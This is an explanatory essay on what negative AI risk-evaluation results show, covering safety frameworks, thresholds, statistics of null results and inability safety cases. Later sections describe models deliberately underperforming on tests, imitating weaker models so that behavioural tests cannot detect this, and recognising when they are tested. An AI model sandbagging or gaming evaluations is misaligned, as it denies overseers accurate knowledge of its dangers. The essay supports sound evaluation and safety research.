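# When AI risk evaluations find little danger: what negative results show and how they are used

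## How an evaluation can count in a model's favour

A risk evaluation is a study meant to show whether an AI system could cause serious harm, through what it can do or how it behaves. In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran one on 153 people with little laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers who could consult large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did not complete a set of virus-building tasks significantly more often than volunteers who had only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues presented this outcome to 65 forecasters who had already estimated the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, and 26 of them lowered their estimates.

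An evaluation that finds danger gives a developer a reason to add precautions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's own rules, that finding called for stronger safeguards. An evaluation that finds little danger can give a developer a reason to do without such precautions, but it is harder to establish how good a reason that is and how often developers act on it.

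### What evaluations test, and who runs them

Some risk evaluations test behaviour, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intended. Others test capability, meaning what the model would enable somebody to accomplish. A perfectly obedient model may still help a malicious user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends that capability evaluations measure the risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has. It compares actors to people on a ladder. A state weapons programme starts high up, with money, staff and materials, while a novice starts near the bottom, and AI may supply rungs that only the novice needs. Uplift is researchers' term for how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. An uplift evaluation therefore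 has to specify an actor, a harmful outcome and a comparison before it can produce a positive or negative result.

The choice of task also affects the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices working on biology problems at a computer were right about 5% of the time without a model and over 17% of the time with one. Active Site's study, in which volunteers had to do the work with their hands, had a negative result, though both studies address the worry that AI will help amateurs make pathogens.

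Active Site's trial took eight weeks, and few developers could run one like it for every release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for automated tests on every model it covers and reserves "deep dives" for cases that need more evidence. A deep dive may include experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, assessments by outsiders, or laboratory studies. All of this depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI committed to testing versions of its models that hardly ever refuse a request, at their most capable settings, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance.

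It matters who ran an evaluation, because a company that tests its own product stands to gain from finding nothing. Developers test their own models and largely decide for themselves when to involve anyone else. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would seek outside evaluation of a capability if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing and if a suitable evaluator was available. Governments also test models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has compared frontier models with human experts in biology and chemistry. Independent evaluators include Active Site and the nonprofit METR. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

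### Thresholds and precautions

An evaluation result has an effect only once someone decides how to respond to it. AI companies have made some of those decisions in advance in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link evaluation results to precautions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul the following May, and by December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must take stronger precautions. Only seven include a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing. This gap is a problem for negative results because the easiest way to get one is to put little effort into the test.

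OpenAI's 2025 framework covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For each automated test, staff set in advance a score which suggests that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below the set level, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend "no further action". It can also ask for a deep dive, or decide from all the evidence that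 the model has reached the threshold despite its scores. The company's leaders make the final decision. These details may change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, was more explicit about the burden of proof. A model could keep a lighter set of safeguards, called ASL-2, only if testing showed that its abilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds. If Anthropic could not show this, even because the tests were inconclusive, it would act as though the model had crossed the thresholds and apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. To rule out the thresholds for automating AI research, Anthropic would accept proof that a model could not yet handle a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight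 hours, reasoning that a model that failed this easier test could not pass the harder one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed safety levels and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once a model reaches a threshold. This brings it closer to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases have long been used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. For current systems, they sketch an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm, even if it tries. They add that showing a model falls below a threshold is reassuring only if the developer can also explain why models below that threshold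 are safe enough.

A model that tests negative for one capability threshold can still test positive for a lower one. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" below the critical levels in its framework, which it had revised the previous September (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls for proportionate assessment and mitigation at these lower levels, where a risk is significant but not yet critical.

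Lawmakers have adopted the same structure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, as METR quotes it, agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

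### Finding nothing and showing that there is little to find

An evaluation's result is negative if the testers do not find the danger they looked for, and positive if they do. The exculpatory value of a negative result is how strong a reason it gives to release a model, relax a precaution or lower an estimate of risk. A negative result can have almost no exculpatory value because the testers made little effort, studied novices when experts are the likelier culprits, or looked for a danger that nobody was going to take precautions against anyway.

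Whether a negative result changes a decision depends on the default precaution, which is what a decision-maker would do about a risk if nobody ran an evaluation. If a company already plans to release a model with its ordinary safeguards, a negative result only confirms that plan. If the company would otherwise have held the model back for six months, the same result lets people use it six months sooner.

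"No evidence of danger" can describe three different situations. In one, nobody has tested the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy required no further testing of a model unless it was notably more capable than the last one to go through a full assessment. Testing was triggered by a fourfold increase in effective compute (a proxy for overall capability) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. This is a sensible way to save effort, but any reassurance it offers comes from the older model's results and the assumption that little has changed since.

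In another kind of case, a test has found no effect. In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of the volunteers with LLMs finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without. Only nine people finished in all, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without them, and with LLMs raising it to 2.6 times that rate.

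Finally, a test may show that the danger lies below a stated level. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, and that an effect larger than about 2.6-fold was unlikely. That is useful to a decision-maker who knows whether a 2.5-fold effect would be tolerable, but the frameworks give little help in deciding this. OpenAI's High threshold is defined by "meaningful" assistance, with no number attached, so it is unclear whether such an effect would cross it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a much more definite target, a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Their safety case also allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer has to make the case again.

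Whether a negative result shows that there is little danger to find depends on the evaluation's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a danger that exists. When sensitivity is low, a dangerous system is likely to get a negative result, which is called a false negative. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in its framework, which treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, "rather than a ceiling".

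### What a negative result can decide

The most obvious use of a negative result is to permit release. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that until then its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. The harm a mistaken result can do depends on how the model is released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter later or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, cannot do either for copies already downloaded, and its negative result has to hold for modified versions too. OpenAI therefore says that when it plans to release a model's weights, its tests should, for example, include training the model further.

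A developer may also plan to release the model whatever the result, and use the evaluation to decide how strongly to protect it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, ASL-2 protections included published documentation, usage rules, training against harmful answers, and security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 required protections that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security against criminals and other non-state groups trying to steal the model. A negative result saves the developer the extra money and engineering time that ASL-3 would take, and avoids the stricter filters that would have blocked some legitimate requests.

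The frameworks of these two companies, however, leave little room for removing a precaution that is already in force. OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, but that depends on a judgement about the rival, which OpenAI cannot make by testing its own model. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits the company to keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now. Relaxing them would conflict with that commitment, even if a later test suggested that the original alarm was mistaken.

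Legislators can cite negative results when they decline to regulate. Their case is harder to make than a developer's, because a law governs a whole class of systems, including ones not yet built, and a trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence about the models of 2027. Negative results seem a better argument for waiting, or for a narrower rule, than for no rule. CSIS recommends aiming safeguards at the particular barrier that AI is weakening, and negative results can help identify the barriers that still hold.

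Finally, researchers and funders may take a negative result as a reason to work on something else, though they can also change priorities without one. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research and dropped persuasion from its framework, and it based neither change on a negative test result. For the nuclear change it cited physical barriers and the difficulty of studying weapons outside classified settings. It dropped persuasion because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, according to its explanation.

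### Why it matters whether reassurance counts

Much of this research exists to produce evidence about risk, and its value depends on which results can change a decision. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected improvement in a decision from learning a result before making it. Suppose a study has a one in ten chance of finding a serious danger. If only that finding could change what anyone does, the study's practical value would depend entirely on that chance. If a negative result can also spare a developer an expensive safeguard, or free a research team to work on a worse problem, then the more likely outcome has value too.

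The precautions planned by default determine which evaluation results can change a decision. A government that plans to do nothing about a risk can change course only in response to evidence of danger. A developer that plans to install every safeguard it has could change its plan only after a negative result, since evidence of danger would confirm it.

Someone who would raise their estimate of risk after a positive result has to lower it, at least slightly, after a negative one, even if the change is too small to affect their decisions. Before the results of its trial were in, Active Site asked for forecasts of how estimates of biological risk would change under different outcomes. Having such forecasts on record makes it harder for the people who gave them to take an alarming result seriously but dismiss a reassuring one.

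Whether negative results should play a part in these decisions depends on several empirical questions. How much danger does a negative result rule out, given the test's size and the effort put into it? As models improve, can developers keep arguing that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm? In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". What have controlled trials found about biological uplift, and for whom? How often has a negative result led a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, or to protect it more lightly? Do outsiders who check a company's reassuring report agree with it? Do researchers, officials and the public lower their estimates of the risk as far as the evidence warrants? How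 much does the chance of a negative result add to the expected value of running a study?

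## The statistics of finding nothing

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous in a specific way, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. It runs an evaluation with a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that six in ten dangerous models would test positive, and a false-alarm rate of 10%, meaning that one in ten harmless models would.

Of 1,000 models in this position, 100 would be dangerous, and 40 of those would test negative. Of the 900 harmless models, 810 would test negative. That makes 850 negative results, 40 of them from dangerous models, so a negative result should lower the developer's estimate from 10% to about 4.7%. A positive result should raise it to 40%, because 60 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones would test positive.

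This is an application of Bayes' rule. The odds of danger after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability from a dangerous model to its probability from a harmless one. For the negative result, the ratio is 40% to 90%, which cuts the odds by a factor of 2.25. If the developer raises the sensitivity to 95%, the ratio becomes 5% to 90%, which cuts the odds by a factor of 18 and brings the estimated probability of danger down to about 0.6%. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, Halsey (2025) reports a convention under which a factor of 3 is moderate evidence that an effect is absent and a factor of 10 is strong evidence. By that convention, a negative result is less than moderate evidence of no danger at the original sensitivity and strong evidence at 95%.

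Fewer false alarms would hardly help. Even if the first evaluation never raised one, a negative result would still leave the estimate at 4.3%. But Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that very frequent false alarms do make a negative result much less informative. A red-team campaign, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave, might succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

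The two possible updates must cancel out on average. Before the test, the developer expects a negative result with probability 85% and a positive one with probability 15%. Weighted by those probabilities, the two possible new estimates, 4.7% and 40%, average to the 10% it started with. The estimate will probably fall by about 5 points, but it may rise by 30. Both changes are correct, although an onlooker might suspect an alarmist bias in a company that halves its estimate after good news and quadruples it after bad news. The fall is smaller because the developer already expected a negative result.

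The same arithmetic reveals a bias in a developer that would raise its estimate from 10% to 40% after a positive result but leave it at 10% after a negative one. Its average future estimate is 14.5%, so it should either adopt that estimate now or be willing to lower its estimate after a negative result.

All of this assumes a known sensitivity. Testers can estimate it by running the evaluation on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and checking how often the evaluation detects that capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the detection rate. Repeating a weak evaluation is a poor substitute for this check. A second negative result from the test with 60% sensitivity would lower the estimate to about 2.1%, but only if the second run had an independent chance of catching what the first missed. A dangerous model that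 passed because nobody thought of the right prompt will probably pass again.

### "No significant difference"

Controlled studies usually report their results differently, as a test of statistical significance. Researchers assume that the treatment makes no difference and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. If that would happen more than 5% of the time, they call the difference "not significant". Halsey reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly interpret this as "there is no difference".

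The classic warning is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note by two medical statisticians (Altman and Bland, 1995). Its main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. The Active Site trial also had a wide interval, so its result needs the same caution.

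Altman and Bland add that the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance if a medically worthwhile difference existed. A test at the conventional level has the same 5% chance when there is no difference at all. The trial's sensitivity therefore equalled its false-alarm rate, so by Bayes' rule its nonsignificant result should not have changed anyone's opinion about whether such a difference existed.

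Mistakes of this kind can do harm. Of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack (mostly streptokinase), only five found a statistically significant benefit. Pooling the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. According to Altman and Bland, doctors took a long time to recognize the treatment's value because so many of the trials had been non-significant.

Still, a study that finds nothing can be good evidence of no effect. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* calculated how strongly each of 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine* favoured "no effect" over "some effect". The support for "no effect" was strong on average but varied widely, and it was generally stronger in studies with larger samples.

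Equivalence tests deal with the problem by reversing the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researchers state the smallest effect that would matter. They then assume that the true effect is at least that big and test whether the data contradict this. Halsey's invented example compares the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting, where a difference under 10 beats a minute would be too small to matter. An ordinary test finds no significant difference. The researcher then runs two more tests, one to see whether the data rule out an increase of more than 10 beats and the other a decrease of more than 10. If the data rule out both, the researcher can say that any difference is negligible. Otherwise, the study is inconclusive and needs more data.

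Risk evaluations generally need to test only one of the two directions, because a model that makes people worse at building weapons is not a concern. The one-directional version is a non-inferiority test. Drug researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin, and AI evaluators could use it to show that a model does not help people by more than a stated amount. The result depends on the margin chosen. On Active Site's pooled estimate, the study would pass with a margin of threefold uplift but fail with twofold.

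Testers have to choose the margin in advance, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the data satisfy. AI companies often don't state one at all. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI for not explaining what results would have changed its conclusion that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats.

### Ruling out a success rate

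Many evaluations have no control group. The testers set a model the same kind of task over and over and count how often it succeeds, hoping to show that its true success rate is below some threshold, p₀. The logic is that of the non-inferiority test. They assume that the rate is as high as p₀ and calculate how likely they would have been to see so few successes. With *k* successes in *n* independent trials, that probability is

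P(*k* or fewer successes) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) p₀ⁱ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. If the result is 5% or less, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p₀.

When the model never succeeds, the formula simplifies to (1 − p₀)ⁿ. For a threshold of 5%, 0.95ⁿ first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so the testers need 59 trials. For a threshold of 1%, they need 299. The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success. If the model succeeds once, the number of trials needed rises from 59 to 93 for the 5% threshold and from 299 to 473 for the 1% threshold.

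A safe model can also fail this test. A model with a true success rate of 1%, far below a 5% threshold, has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 trials. If it does, the testers cannot clear it. They can reduce that risk by running more trials and allowing a few successes.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) sets out this test formally and offers a sequential version. After every trial, testers compare how well an acceptable success rate and a dangerous one fit the results so far, and they stop once one fits sufficiently better than the other. When the capability is absent, this version gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average.

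They also deal with evaluations that cover several capabilities. If a developer tests ten capabilities at the 5% level, and the model sits exactly at the threshold on every one, the developer has about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each capability would have to pass at the 0.5% level, which would require 104 clean trials instead of 59. The Simes correction, which considers the results together, is usually less strict. A developer needs a correction like these if it relaxes its safeguards one capability at a time, but not if it relaxes them only when the model is clear on all ten, because a model with even one dangerous capability would still have to pass the test for that capability.

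Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning that the evaluations had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. The table illustrates how this happens by showing the chance that a model with a given true success rate will not succeed even once.

| True success rate | 59 trials | 299 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials |
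|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 55% | 5.0% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 81% |

The last two columns match the sizes of AdvBench and a subset of SafetyBench, two public test sets in an audit by Kaur. Most of the audit's eight sets measure how often a model gives unsafe answers rather than what it can do, but the arithmetic is the same. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers, but none has the about 3,000 prompts needed to rule out 0.1%.

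Kaur does not dismiss clean results, and the calculations support that. If the two hypotheses are that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. Even a run with one harmful answer would favor the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would typically give about five. A clean run is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

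The more attempts an attacker gets, the lower the threshold should be. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help a great deal when the attacker can easily tell which one worked, as with attack code that can be tested by running it, but they help little if the attacker cannot recognise the right answer among 99 wrong ones.

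These statistics also assume that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the rest. If each family has 25 prompts and the correlation within each family is only 0.1, Kaur's correction implies that 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. Similarly, when an expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, they count as one trial.

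Repeated runs of the same task also matter when testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), models attempted each of 20 tasks eight times, and the damage they did was intermittent. If a task goes wrong on one run in eight, an audit that runs it once will miss the problem seven times out of eight. The four most capable models each did damage on only one task, compared with seven for the smallest model, but the remaining damage was no easier for an audit to find.

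### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Extra trials make an estimate more precise only for the prompts, tools and settings in the test. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests are fundamentally limited to setting a lower bound on what a model can do. When a model succeeds at a task, it has shown that it can do at least that much. When it fails, a better prompt, more training or better supporting software might have let it succeed, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of it.

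Their best example comes from a cybersecurity benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A thousand more trials with the original setup would have measured the 5% rate more precisely, but would not have shown that better tools could raise it to 71%.

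*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a later theoretical paper, sharpens the objection. It shows that a finite number of tests can establish a model's average performance on tasks drawn from a known source, but cannot in general settle a claim about every task in a large family, because the model may behave differently on a small set of tasks that nobody tried. An example of such a claim is "This model will not help with any bioweapon request, however worded."

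A model might also underperform on purpose. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can pass as one that draws no more than the evaluator does, and that no behavioural test can detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model. In Bayesian terms, the imitator and the weak model produce the same result with the same probability, so the result cannot shift the odds between them. Any argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model was cooperating.

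Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that a failed attempt to bring out a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is missing. That seems too sweeping. If skilled testers would have succeeded with 95% of dangerous models, their failure is strong evidence by the arithmetic above, though not proof. But the 95% is hard to justify. A positive control measures how well testers find a capability in a model already known to have it, and a new model may have the capability in a form that only a technique not yet invented will bring out. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against confident claims about sensitivity than against treating negative results as evidence.

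In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) mathematically model test results as a lower bound on an AI system's danger. They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and estimate a system's danger as the highest level at which any test detects something. The model has no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per level of the scale, the chance that the estimate is more than *g* levels too low is e^(−*kg*).

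The results depend heavily on where the testing stops. Suppose that systems eventually reach level 10 and that the threshold for concern is level 5. With the weaker of two illustrative sets of tests, the chance of never noticing that a system has crossed the threshold is just under 10%. That chance rises to 40% if there is very little testing above level 6, and to over 80% if the threshold itself lies well inside the poorly tested region. In that last case, the stronger set of tests does no better.

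Bova and colleagues leave the question of what a system cannot do to future work, but their formula can also give an upper bound on danger. Setting e^(−*kg*) to 5% gives *g* = 3/*k*, which is the rule of three with the detection rate in place of the number of trials. With 95% confidence, the true level of danger is no more than 3/*k* above the estimate. At a detection rate of 2 per level, the margin is a useful 1.5 levels. At 0.1, the rate in the poorly tested region, it is 30 levels on a scale that has only ten. Calculating this bound requires testers to know how sensitive their tests are at levels of danger they have not yet seen.

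A developer worried about misuse only has to bound what attackers could get out of the model, which may be much less than its full potential. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle if evaluators were better than attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities, though they think current evaluations fall well short. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives an example in which a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team outnumbers the likely pool of such terrorists and is probably more skilled, so the terrorists probably cannot do anything with the model that the team cannot.

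This argument holds only for a fixed deployment, and only while attackers' methods stay roughly the same. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the test as techniques improve. For an open-weight model, the red team would have to outdo everyone who might ever work on it, or, as Redwood Research puts it, "the entirety of the ML research community". The argument also fails if the model deliberately underperforms during the test and might not do so later.

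Knowing how a model was built can put an upper bound on its abilities, which no amount of testing can do. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Its architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. Most dangerous abilities are harder to rule out. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* takes a rougher approach. It starts from the tasks on which developers have trained a model most intensively, where little hidden ability should remain. It then assumes that with better elicitation the model could do equally well on messier real-world tasks, and treats that level as the ceiling. This is a reasonable guess, but it could be wrong if some ability comes more easily to models than the tasks their developers chose to train.

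The remaining option is to show that a model would have to be far more capable than it looked in order to be dangerous. Testers can then be confident even if they do not know exactly how much they have missed. *Safety Cases* (2024) also makes this point with GPT-2. The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but nobody can be certain what better supporting software might add to a model after its release, so developers need to show a large margin of safety. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that confidence in this kind of argument should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold.

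## The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous

Suppose a model fails a set of hacking puzzles and its developer releases it without special protection against hackers. That decision is reasonable only if, among other things, the puzzles resemble real attacks and the testers elicited the model's best performance. An inability argument is a safety case for the claim that a model is too weak to do serious harm. It includes these assumptions explicitly so that others can check them.

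The standard version comes from Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases*, which compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, or because he is honest. It is also safe if the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, and in that case nobody needs to guard it. An inability argument likewise has to hold with every restriction removed, even if anyone could download the model. A developer who can make one therefore has a reason to skip costly safeguards. It has six premises:

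1. A red team has worked out how people using the model, or the model acting alone, could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous steps, and a model that cannot do them could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, meaning extra training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
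5. The model will remain incapable for as long as people use it, whatever it learns and however they modify it.
6. The red team is roughly as good as real attackers, and as the model itself, at finding ways to cause harm.

The argument works only if all six premises are true. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%. If any premise is false, the developer has not shown that the model is safe, though it may still be safe.

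*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from cybersecurity. It breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main scenario, somebody with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver finds a string of characters hidden in a target system. The testers would give the same puzzles to people at different skill levels, to learn what score separates a novice from an apprentice. If the model scores below the apprentices, the developer concludes that it cannot raise a novice to their level.

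### Choosing what the model has to fail

No red team can list every route to harm, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the scenarios that require the least skill. A model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one.

People who struggle with easy tasks usually do worse on harder ones, but models can find different things difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's report from September 2026, gives results on real software and hardware for two OpenAI models. The older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top category, so difficulty still mattered, and small numbers of challenges might explain part of the pattern. But anyone who tested Sol only on the easy challenges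 and expected it to do worse on the hard ones would have been wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which examines an inability argument inherited from Google DeepMind, lists a related objection, that comparing an AI system with humans may understate the risk if the system uses strategies no human would.

The cyber template has no tests for entirely new kinds of attack, since nobody knows what to test for. Goemans and colleagues instead rely on the developer to watch for them after release, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. They acknowledge that a developer would have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that monitoring may come too late for an open-weight model. This part of the template therefore depends on a safeguard rather than on the model's inability to cause harm.

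Proxy tasks are necessary because directly testing whether a model can help make a bioweapon would be dangerous. One example in *Safety Cases* is answering more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. A model that passes might still be harmless, since knowing the answers is only part of making a weapon. But the argument succeeds only if a model that fails is harmless, so a good proxy task is easier than the harmful task it stands in for. A model that can't build a working virus from scratch might still be able to help a trained biologist with one step. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of replacing a proxy task found to be particularly difficult with an easier one.

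Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. They suggest having outsiders validate the choice of tasks. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that independent experts write a "risk case" against the model, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that assessors would concentrate on what could go wrong.

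Even with well-chosen tasks, the pass mark can be arbitrary. To say that a model scoring 40% is too weak to help a novice, testers need to know how novices and apprentices score without the model, and how much a model with that score would help them in a real attack. Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in an experiment may not share an attacker's motivation or constraints, and that the lack of reliable data on uplift makes an inability argument less credible.

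### Getting the model to do its best

Fine-tuning is a stronger test of what a model can do than prompting alone. The testers do the proxy tasks themselves, train the model on records of their work and see whether it can then do the tasks. Clymer and colleagues called this the gold standard in 2024. They considered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, less informative when it fails, because it can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces.

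Training on demonstrations can also miss an ability. The model might be able to do the task by a different method than the one demonstrated, or the demonstrations might be too few or too similar. The training might fail for technical reasons, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have a limited understanding of when the method works. Attackers may also have better training examples. A state could own a private database of software flaws, as Goemans and colleagues note, and train a model on examples that no evaluator has seen.

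Developers have often not got far enough to face these problems. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that there was limited evidence that it had done so. OpenAI later ran a study of this kind before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. One commenter recalled warning colleagues in 2022 that dangerous-capability tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. That is a fair description of a test that a developer uses to clear a model for anyone to download, but it is too harsh when the worry is a novice typing questions into a chatbot, because the novice will not be training the model.

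More ordinary choices about how to run a test can also change its result. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, collected examples in June 2025 in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, which gave the model one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from its predecessor. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but a gap that large suggests that at least one of the two set-ups did not measure the most its model could do.

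In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to underperform on purpose. They also considered this problem less important for an argument about misuse than for an argument about a model's own aims. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which weakens negative results about their behaviour.

### After the release

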